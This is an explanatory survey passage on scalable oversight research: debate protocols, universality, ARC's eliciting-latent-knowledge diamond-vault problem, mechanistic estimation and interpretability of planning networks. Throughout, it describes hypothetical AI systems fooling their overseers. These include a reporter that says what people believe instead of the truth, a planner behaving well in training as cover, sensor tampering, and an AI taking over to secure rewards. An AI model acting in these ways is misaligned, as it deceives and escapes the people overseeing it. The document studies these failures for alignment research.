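In practical universality, the debaters are limited but can use C as a hint. Suppose C knows that RSA-2048 has factors because it ran the test. Debaters who share C's weights and activations can know this too, but they can't learn the factors from C, because C doesn't know them. A perfect opponent would find the factors and expose the false claim.

The reasoning fails when it replaces an opponent who can find any error with one who knows only what C knows. Such an opponent can know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument for it is false. A universal overseer needs to know only that the conclusion is false to match C, but in a debate the opponent must also identify the false step to convince the judge.

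Barnes and Christiano describe the loss in terms of computational complexity. With perfect debaters, the original protocol covered PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Cross-examination extended the protocol to NEXP, where the proof of an answer may be exponentially long. When the debaters have only a reasonable amount of computing time, Barnes and Christiano can essentially trust only conclusions in MA, where the proof is short enough to write out and check.

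For such short proofs, the debaters could write down the whole argument and have it checked by a model trained to imitate a human. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even if the AI's own version of an argument is short, the version a person can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce. An expert can often be 90% sure of an answer but unable to write an argument that would make a layperson 90% sure. This gap matters most when C relies on methods that have no clean justification.

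HCH has this problem too. A comment under Barnes and Christiano's post describes the equivalent problem in iterated amplification, which arises when a question is divided into subquestions, some of which the model can't answer. A tree that divides a question badly and gets the wrong answer can look just like one that divides it well and gets the right answer, unless someone unpacks the whole tree.

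### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. The prover, Alice, answers a question and divides the argument for her answer into q smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each claim. Alice chooses which one to examine next and says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. This continues for d levels, until a human can judge the last claim directly.

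Alice earns a reward if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error. Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.9, but his probabilities for its parts imply only 0.6. If Alice said that 0.9 was too high, she gains 0.3 on average, and Bob loses the same amount. In the last round, the human's judgement replaces Bob's estimates for the parts. The stakes grow with every round, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob gains more than she could have lost earlier.

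Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the part is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is zero, so Bob has neutralised the obfuscated argument without finding the error.

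The theorem makes two promises. First, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, if she knows the answer to every smaller claim and her argument is stable. The number ρ measures how stable the argument is, with smaller values being better. Second, whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

P(Alice's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

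where η is a small allowance for error. This second promise doesn't need stability. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, an honest Alice gets at least 1/256, while an Alice who is right 60% of the time gets at most 0.6/256 plus η. Training therefore rewards her for being right more often.

The difference between those payoffs is only 1/640, so η must be even smaller, and the bound on Bob's size grows with 1/η². The bound also contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is over a billion when q is 10. Bob's computation is comparable to Alice's only if she divides each claim into a small, fixed number of parts. The proof also constructs Bob using the correct answers, which trainers don't have, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training would find him.

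If training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it, she answers correctly more than 1 − 5ε of the time. An ε of 1% therefore gives more than 95% accuracy. In the example with ρ = 4 and d = 3, Alice may then lack the necessary knowledge on at most one question in 25,600, and her argument may lack the necessary stability on at most one in 25,600.

### Which arguments are stable

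An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each of its parts has at most a probability ε of being wrong, its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues originally defined stability in a way that made their main theorem incorrect. Three researchers who later joined the project found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 studies support the drug, one mistake overturns the majority and ρ is 50. A proof in which every step must be correct is no better, since its ρ equals its number of steps.

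The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct and both debaters know it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. It stops Alice from benefiting from an obfuscated argument, but leaves open how to distinguish her argument from an honest one with the same structure. They suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

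*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the guarantee without covering more problems. In its protocol, Bob wins immediately if he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks one of her claims at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument. In the drug example, if Alice says that 66 studies support the drug when a majority do not, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so a random pick finds a false one about a quarter of the time.

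One debate over d levels catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, or 1/64 if ρ is 4 and d is 3. Running 200 debates would catch it about 96% of the time. This bound holds for each question, whereas the 2025 theorem guarantees good answers only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for it. An argument that divides each claim into two necessary parts has a ρ of 2. After 20 rounds, a checker needs about 840,000 human judgements, most of the roughly one million claims, to be right at least 90% of the time. To get around this limit, a protocol would need some other access to human judgement, and Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could read a person's judgement like computer code.

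The first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate failed for more basic reasons. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used models with one to eight billion parameters to answer questions about long passages. The estimator's probabilities did not steadily improve, and the prover barely changed during training. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims drifted away from the original claim, and the estimator's guesses stayed near 50%. Guan and Hou don't consider this a refutation of the theory. Their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they did not test obfuscated arguments, so the result is little evidence of whether a more capable Bob could handle one.

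### Correct verdicts or everything C knows

One part of the 2025 proof comes close to epistemic dominance. Alice must be unable to distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth, meaning that no test she can run reveals a consistent error in them on average over the questions. But Bob has to pass only Alice's tests, and only on the claims that come up in their debates, while a universal overseer has to match every belief that a reasonable ascription assigns to C.

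The theorem therefore gives correct verdicts only on questions that have a stable argument whose parts Alice can answer. It doesn't give the judge everything another computation knows. For example, C may have learned from millions of trials that a sequence of network traffic disables the security logs. Even if both debaters know this too, the honest one can't establish it if the only argument a person could follow is long and depends on every step.

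Trainers could instead put the burden of proof on Alice and approve only actions she can show to be safe. The judge then doesn't need to learn how the attack works, because Alice can't reliably win a debate for a false claim of safety. This is a less restrictive version of the rule that rejects whatever an overseer can't follow, since the judge can accept some arguments too long to read.

But safety claims are often unstable. If a plan has 1,000 steps and is safe only when every step is, one mistake overturns the claim and ρ is 1,000. The protocol will reject the plan, even if Alice knows it is harmless, unless she can find many independent pieces of evidence that the whole plan is safe.

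## The guarded diamond: from universality to eliciting latent knowledge

In both debate and HCH, an overseer learns what a computation knows through questions and arguments that people can follow. In 2020 Christiano used the term "inaccessible information" for knowledge that the overseer may never learn this way.

Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next. Its trainers can check the predictions against what she says. To predict her well, the model may need to represent what she is thinking, but the trainers cannot check claims about her thoughts. Christiano counts information as accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly. Alex Flint gives another example in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*. People who had machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics could train a network on a few hundred days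 of planetary positions, and might get excellent forecasts while still knowing nothing about gravity.

Trainers could try rewarding the model for plausible, consistent descriptions of Alice's thoughts. Christiano worried that the model might use everything it knows to work out which description would please the trainers. That description would earn at least as much reward as the truth, and more whenever the truth sounds odd.

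He also saw an asymmetry that favours dangerous systems. People who want AI to plan for human flourishing need access to one particular quantity that is very hard to check. An AI competing with them for resources could pursue any long-term goal, so only one such goal has to be accessible.

### What Christiano kept and what he gave up

Christiano wrote at the time that he had not become more pessimistic about iterated amplification. A month later he published a different algorithm, and Wei Dai asked him in the comments under *My research methodology* (2021) how the two fitted together. In that post, Christiano describes how he proposes an alignment method and then looks for a plausible story in which it fails. He replied to Dai that he had been writing about the same kinds of hard cases as in *Towards formalizing universality*, and that he had meant to clarify them more than to change his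 views.

He told Rohin Shah that until the middle of 2017 he thought something like iterated amplification might work without too many big changes, but that by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamental extra ingredients. So his doubts are older than his definition of universality, which he arrived at by working through what an overseer would need to know.

The hope that a system could do all its learning inside the tree of people had faded most. Suppose training compares a huge number of physical models with a huge number of videos and keeps the best one. The reasons for trusting that model include intermediate results, such as how well each candidate did on each half of the videos. There are too many of these results for the trained system to memorise, and recomputing them for every question would take far too long. Nobody in the tree can then explain why the model deserves trust, and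 neither can a debater. Even so, Christiano told Shah that it was not "super obvious" that the approach couldn't work.

In 2020 Christiano did not find it very plausible that amplification or debate could keep working on their own as AI became more capable. He also called iterated amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up. In *AMA*, an online question session, he said he had left OpenAI largely to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions. At ARC, he and two colleagues then built a test case for the problem.

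### A vault with a camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI works like the planner Christiano described in 2018. It uses a model to predict what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and looks for a sequence whose video it expects people to rate highly.

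One sequence of actions might keep a thief out, while another might let the thief replace the diamond with a fake or hang a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would show a diamond on its pedestal either way, and the actions are too complicated for people to tell the plans apart. More cameras would help, but a sophisticated enough plan could fool those too. Christiano and colleagues also don't want the owner to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

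The prediction model must represent the tampering in some form to predict what the camera will show, as in the case of the plan that switches off the security logs. Christiano and colleagues use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) for the problem of training a model to report such facts.

### Two reporters with the same score

The simplest attempt gives the model a second output, called the reporter, which answers questions using the model's internal calculations. Trainers collect scenes in which people are sure what happened, and reward the reporter for answering correctly. They hope it will stay honest in scenes that people can't judge.

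To test this hope, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the model and people reason with different Bayes nets, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities. The model might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people might have one for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". A reporter called the direct translator uses the model's variables to find the diamond and reports where it is. A reporter called the human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that belief.

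| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault keeps the thief out | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief hangs up a picture, but its edge shows | Diamond in a visible frame | No | No |
| The thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

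Trainers can label only the first three scenes reliably, and both reporters get all three right, so the training scores don't favour the direct translator. If people mislabel a scene, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistake.

### Giving the overseer more help

The obvious response is to make the people harder to fool, so that the training scenes include cleverer thefts. One person could operate the vault, trick the others, and then supply the true label. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer's answer loses points because that answer doesn't match the operator's label.

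But a reporter that checks all hundred would not. It still reasons entirely in human terms, only more thoroughly than any one observer. It will fail later, when the AI uses a trick that depends on physics no human knows, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory.

AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues grant that iterated amplification, debate and similar methods might work as well as anyone could hope, producing assistants that do science and honestly explain what they find. The human simulator would then imitate a very well-informed human. Whether any trick would still fool that human depends on how much computation the assistants need. Gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which networks learn, may acquire some knowledge with less computation than any process made of steps that people understand. For instance,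 training an AI to explain why a protein folds as it does could take much more computation than training one to just predict the shape. A developer who wants to stay competitive would then run out of budget before the overseer caught up.

This brings Christiano close to Yudkowsky's complaint that a search can find what a team of people reasoning in small steps cannot. Christiano and his co-authors claim only that the case is plausible and that nobody has ruled it out. That is enough for them because they want a method that works in the worst case.

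The last attempt at better training data in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is imitative generalisation. It searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict the videos best, instead of teaching them through science. The best picture may have no variable for diamonds or robbers, so people could predict every pixel and still be unable to say whether the diamond was safe.

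Christiano and colleagues think the overseer might still succeed, and they compare it to a civilisation that receives the source code of the simulation it lives in. Discovering the code might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching it to everyday objects might take only a few, because the right match could be obvious once someone saw it. They want to describe how a team of people, or an amplification tree, would recognise that match given enough time, and then use the description to train a reporter.

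Their plan for using a solution also keeps amplified humans. In their deliberately silly example, an AI that trains by baking cakes for scores out of ten takes over the world to make people give it tens. To avoid this, developers would search for instructions that let an amplified human bake equally good cakes. A solution to ELK would translate any opaque instructions, and the amplified human would use the translated knowledge to score possible futures.

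### The diamond in the terms of universality

Christiano and colleagues do not set the problem out in the vocabulary of universality, but the pieces correspond closely:

| Universality | The diamond case |
|---|---|
| The computation, C | The prediction model, the training that produced it, and the search over plans |
| The overseer, A | The people judging a plan, with the reporter's answers |
| An ascription | The claim that the model knows the diamond is gone |
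| A bridging hypothesis | The direct translator's rules for getting from points in space to "the diamond is in the vault" |

Suppose the model's variables imply a 2% chance that the diamond is in the vault, while an overseer who relies on the human simulator gives 99%. An observer who learned what the model believed would also say about 2%, so the overseer fails to dominate the model. An overseer who uses the direct translator already says 2%, so learning what the model believed would not change that estimate.

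ELK is less demanding than universality in that it does not depend on a general rule for which ascriptions are reasonable. *Eliciting latent knowledge* does not formally define knowledge, but it rejects a method only for clear failures, in which the model gives a plainly wrong answer to a straightforward question. Signs that the model knew the right answer include that something in its computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking explains why it predicts well.

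One of their examples distinguishes an acceptable report from a wrong one. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "seven" when someone asks for a random number. A reporter may attribute that to chance, because people have no better explanation for the machines to contradict. But if the machines make him say "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France, the reporter would be wrong to say that he learned it at school.

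Leaving the unclear cases for later avoids some of the trouble with ascriptions. The search-necessity objection is partly about those cases, since a powerful search may find harms that people have no words for. Christiano and colleagues hope that plain questions are enough to keep people safe while they become wiser, and that people can leave the harder judgements to their future selves.

A harmful optimiser inside the model is a further difficulty. Christiano came to the problem by thinking about training that produces a competent agent with its own goals. He looked for ways to learn what such an agent knows instead of using the agent, and translation was the first obstacle. The three authors were unsure whether it made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

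### A supervisor inside the planner

A year later Christiano still expected to rely heavily on AI overseers. In a Slack discussion on 11 December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, he described a planner whose trainers evaluate a random sample of its decisions with help from supervisor AIs. If the evaluations are good enough, any action the planner knows people would dislike on reflection will predictably get a low reward, so training should favour a planner that tries to act well.

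This is the argument for a universal overseer of a rewarded agent, without the formal definition. Christiano's supervisor is a second output of the same network, so it has access to the planner's internal calculations and receives the same data. It resembles the reporter in the vault and has the same weakness. He told Alfour that his research was about cases where the planner implicitly understands something that the supervisor doesn't use in its answers. He also described a separate failure, in which the planner behaves well during training only as a cover.

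Alfour doubted that the supervisor would keep up with the planner. A planner might learn to avoid plans that turn out badly within a day, then learn to plan years ahead and propose something whose harm nobody could foresee. Christiano asked what would give the planner this ability without also giving it to the supervisor. Alfour suggested that the planner would learn new ways of thinking by acting in the world, but Christiano did not see why a supervisor trained on the same experience wouldn't learn them too. Christiano's argument seems stronger, though a supervisor that knows what the planner knows may still not report it.

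Alfour's other doubt is harder to answer. An AI that can keep notes, even with pencil and paper, may become part of a larger system that thinks in ways the network alone does not. Alfour and Christiano agreed in principle that such a system could deliberately disempower everyone without the network representing that fact. A supervisor could then know everything the network knows and still miss the plan, much as the members of an HCH team could run a program that none of them had read. Christiano replied that the supervisor also judges how a plan will affect later systems, so it should give a low rating to a plan that would create a dangerous one. That works only if someone can foresee the danger when the plan is made.

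### From honest answers to reasons

If better training data can't separate the two reporters, trainers could penalise some feature of the human simulator other than its answers. Complexity is an obvious candidate, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking, but the translator could be even more complex. It grows as the prediction model's concepts move further from human ones, while the model of human thinking stays the same size. If the prediction model describes the world in terms of fields, the translator may have to work up through atoms, molecules and solid objects to identify a diamond.

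Trainers could instead favour reporters that need only the early part of the model's calculations. The translator can answer as soon as the model has predicted that a robber takes the diamond, while the simulator also needs the model's prediction of the video. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a careful robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The model can then predict what people will believe before it predicts whether the theft happens. A reporter that uses only the early calculations could stop there and say that the diamond is safe.

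A more promising check is to look for odd patterns across many answers. Suppose people think that a certain kind of action has a 1% chance of protecting the diamond and, independently, a 1% chance of tampering with the camera. The model predicts that the diamond will look safe half the time. When it does, the human simulator rates protection and tampering about equally likely. Averaged over all cases, it gives each a probability of about 25% but gives both together only about 0.25%. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The gap comes from the way people reason back from a video, so it is a sign of the simulator. But a reporter might learn to anticipate the check and adjust its answers to pass.

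Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. If the diamond is in the room after ten minutes, it is usually still there after eleven. One could check that a reporter's answers follow this pattern by running the model on many inputs. Or one might find two units in the network that represent the diamond at those two times, with a strong connection between them. That connection would be a reason, inside the model itself, for the pattern. A human simulator's answers would be consistent because it searches for a story that people find consistent. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they could not say exactly what a reason was.

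Christiano then gave about a 50% chance that ELK was solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. ARC's later work is largely an attempt to make "reason" precise.

### Estimating what a network will do

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues at ARC asked whether there is a general method for estimating a quantity by deduction when no proof is available. Such a method would first treat the parts of a calculation as independent, then correct the estimate for connections identified in an explanation. ARC described the wider aim as combining interpretability with formal verification, which proves that programs behave as intended.

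The researchers first tried to estimate how often language models produce rare outputs. Jacob Hilton of ARC recounts in his talk *Low probability estimation* that methods which look inside the network beat naive sampling, though they were not the best of the methods tested. The team then moved to simpler networks with random weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a definite target, the matching sampling principle. If one runs a network on N random inputs and averages the results, the expected squared error is

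variance of the output / N

If a network says yes 49% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 10,000 samples is typically off by half a percentage point. According to the principle, an algorithm that reads the network's weights and a suitable explanation should do at least as well, on average, with about the same amount of computation.

The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic", meaning that it reasons from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition but gives an example. Suppose the algorithm estimates from a rough argument that a network's output averages 0, then tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm is allowed to count only the hundred inputs it has checked, so its estimate stays close to 0 until there is an explanation of why the other inputs should give 1 too. In 2019 Christiano was willing to let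 HCH trust an opaque method partly because it had worked, but a mechanistic algorithm can't treat a good record on some inputs as evidence about the rest.

Understanding structure should help most with rare disasters. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, so finding one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately with about three million runs in all.

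ARC's first statement of the principle was flawed because the "explanation" could contain the answer. The corrected version requires the algorithm to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, so many that a short explanation couldn't list the answers. A further version requires that finding the explanation take at most a constant factor more computation than training the network. If the two took the same amount, oversight would double the total computation.

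Since the explanation need not be human-readable, this algorithm, unlike a universal overseer, doesn't have to translate what the network knows into English. That removes much of the translation problem, but some of it returns in deciding what counts as a catastrophe. ARC imagines a detector made of AI systems that investigate each output, and acknowledges that a smarter network could fool it. If the detector in the vault has access only to the video, even a perfect estimate of how often it will sound the alarm would not account for thefts hidden by a perfectly faked video.

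Explanations might help with the fake in another way. On an ordinary day, the camera shows a diamond because a diamond is in front of it. If that explanation does not account for a new video of the same scene, the owner has reason to be suspicious, even without knowing what the thief did. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still expects explanations to let trainers reward a result based on what caused it. ARC has spent little time on this lately because he thinks finding the explanations will probably be the bottleneck.

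The results so far concern random problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several of them, including counting the solutions of random 3-SAT formulas. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends the approach to multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer feeds the next.

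One can estimate a unit's average output without sampling. Suppose the unit outputs its input when that input is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs follow a standard bell curve, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging over 10,000 random inputs would typically miss this by about 0.006. ARC's method carries statistical summaries of this kind from layer to layer. ARC reports that for wide networks the method is more accurate than sampling, in theory and in practice, without running the network.

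*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the method must handle trained networks as well as random ones to be useful in practice, and that ARC is working on this. ARC also needs a way to deal with real inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT, for which nobody has a formula like the bell curve. It would need both to apply the method to a network that guards a diamond.

In 2026 Christiano estimated a chance of about 10% that ARC would reach its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI made its researchers' work obsolete. He thought there was a 20–30% chance that the main existing methods would fail before then, and wanted ARC's approach ready as a backup. One of those methods is monitoring, which he expected to stop working once people with untrusted AI advice couldn't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone pointed it out. If ARC's approach was going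 to fail, he thought there was a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

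## Search and hidden knowledge in trained networks

So far, ARC's methods for estimating what a network will do work best on networks with random weights. Other researchers study trained networks and try to read what a search inside them has found. Game-playing networks are good subjects because researchers can check a claim about a network's plan against its later moves.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

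In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a type of neural network that learned to play Sokoban very well from rewards alone, without a built-in planning algorithm or model of the game. It solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move, which suggests that it was searching for a solution. But a large collection of good heuristics might produce the same behaviour.

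An earlier hint that such networks plan came from chess. In 2024 Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, choosing moves with its neural network alone, without its usual tree search. In positions where the program found a single best line, a simple formula applied to the network's internal numbers recovered the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. This was evidence that the network looked ahead, but they did not investigate whether it could plan more generally.

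In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for whole plans in a network trained to play Sokoban. They guessed that the network tracks, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never).

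To test the guess, they trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from a network's internal numbers. Each layer of this network stores 32 numbers per square. For each of five possible values, the probe multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and adds the results, then predicts the value with the highest total. The probe has only 160 weights, too few to work out Sokoban solutions by itself. Probes given the network's internal numbers predicted far better than probes given only the board.

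Across the whole board, the predictions form paths from boxes to targets. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network reroutes a path that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for its first five moves, the paths became better predictions of its later moves. During training, the paths became readable at about the time the network began to benefit from extra thinking time.

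To test whether the network acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They altered its internal numbers so that it would represent the short route as one it would never use and the first step of the long route as part of its plan. An attempt succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made changes of a similar size using probes with random weights.

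| Layer altered | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The gap is large in most cases, so the network seems to use the plans that the probes detect. But a probe can find only what somebody has thought to look for. For example, if the network had also learned how many moves it gets before the game ends, these probes would not have revealed it.

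### How the network searches

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed another network of the same type. They inspected all 96 of its channels by hand instead of training probes. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. They found that 59 channels hold parts of the plan. For example, one might have high values on the squares from which a box will move right. Another 16 mark the next move or the positions of objects, and the remaining 21 showed no pattern the researchers could recognise.

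Because individual channels have clear meanings, the researchers could also read much of the search from the weights that connect them. Some weights respond to boxes and targets by marking the first square of a possible path. Others extend the path one square at a time, usually continuing straight but turning when something is in the way. If the path hits a wall, the network puts a negative value there. The weights that extend paths then carry this value back along the dead end, which erases that path and lets another grow. Where two routes compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

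Several experiments support this account. Erasing what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Doing this to a random 37 of the plan channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers could make the network choose a different move 86.3% of the time by editing the channels that hold the boxes' paths. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

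In the most convincing experiment, the researchers used the explanation to change what the network could do. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and its paths faded out on much larger ones. The researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and the network solved a 40 by 40 level. A mere correlation between channels and moves would have given them no reason to try this.

This is some of the best evidence that people can follow a search that nobody designed. It also supports part of Yudkowsky's objection, since the search arose from training on rewards. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal by its own internal reasoning. They found that this goal differs slightly from the one in training. The trainers deducted 0.1 points for every move, but the values the network uses to compare paths don't depend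 on length. The network usually picks the shorter path only because that path is the first to connect a box to a target. Knowing this, the researchers could get it to choose the longer of two paths.

The explanation is still partial because 21 channels remain unlabelled. They are among the 37 whose stored contents matter least for solving puzzles, so omitting them barely weakens an account of how the network plays. But an overseer who wants to find all the knowledge in the network can't ignore them. In the agent that defends a computer network, knowledge of how to switch off the alarm might take up less than one channel and play no part in the agent's ordinary work.

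The account also does not meet ARC's standard for an explanation, because nobody can use it to calculate how often the network will fail. ARC could not yet do this well even for a model with 432 parameters, and the Sokoban network has about 800,000 in its output stage alone.

Even this account took years to reach. The networks appeared in 2019, the first papers to decode their plans in 2024 and 2025, and the analysis of the weights later in 2025. Someone also had to inspect every channel. A language model such as Llama 3.1 70B has about 2.3 million neurons, roughly 24,000 times the number of channels in the Sokoban network. Sokoban's rules are also simple and completely known, so the researchers already had words for everything they were likely to find.

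### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, may have found ideas that people have no words for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of these ideas and teach them to four of the world's best players.

AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a tree search, which compares possible lines of play. The researchers took a line that the search preferred and others that it rejected, and recorded the network's internal numbers at each step. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfies

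v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ stands for the internal numbers in the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those in a rejected one. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results, which measures how strongly the concept is present. If AlphaZero keeps choosing lines that leave its bishops more active, for instance, v might represent active bishops. Many lists of weights can satisfy the condition, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to set most of the weights to zero.

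This produces many candidates, most of them useless. To find the ideas that could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom agreed with the final version about the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because positions from human games could represent those concepts about as well as positions from AlphaZero's games. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both steps.

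Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the lines AlphaZero had calculated for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
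| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. If Black's pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would have lost.

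Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. All four players studied AlphaZero's lines, so there was no comparison group, and some of the gain may come from learning to look for strange moves in general. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues noted in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another, so the scores may understate how often they found it.

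The result suggests that people can learn some of what a powerful search has found, even when nobody knew beforehand what to look for. However, the method doesn't describe concepts in words. The researchers wrote their own descriptions and warned that these might be incomplete. Christiano's definition counts only what an overseer can report, so a grandmaster who finds the right move but can't explain it has only part of what a universal overseer needs.

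Scoring the players by their agreement with AlphaZero is also reasonable only because AlphaZero is trained to win at chess, which is what a student of chess wants to learn. An overseer, however, has to judge a system whose aims may be bad. If people studied the plans chosen by an agent that hides attacks from its owner, they might learn to choose those plans without learning that the plans hide anything.

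### Models that answer questions about other models

Researchers can hardly inspect millions of neurons by hand, so some train AI models to do it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations (its internal numbers as it processes text) as input and answer questions about them in plain English. This is close to practical universality, in which the overseer receives the computation as a hint.

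In their opening example, the model under investigation has learned to play Taboo, in which it must help the user guess a secret word, "tree", without saying it. The researchers chose the word and taught it to the model by fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a narrow task. The activation oracle then takes the model's activations as input and outputs both the goal of the game and the secret word.

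An oracle can also recover facts that appear nowhere in the text, such as biographical details that the other model learned in fine-tuning, even though the oracle never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracles with existing techniques on four tasks. The best oracles matched or beat every earlier technique that uses a model's internals, and on three of the tasks they beat every other technique, including those that don't use internals. More varied training data improved the oracles further.

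But a correct answer does not prove that an oracle found the answer in the model's activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and then answers from that text alone. Suppose the Taboo player has just hinted that its secret word names something that has bark and loses its leaves in autumn. An oracle that recovers those hints can infer "tree" from them, as a human reader could, without finding the word itself in the activations.

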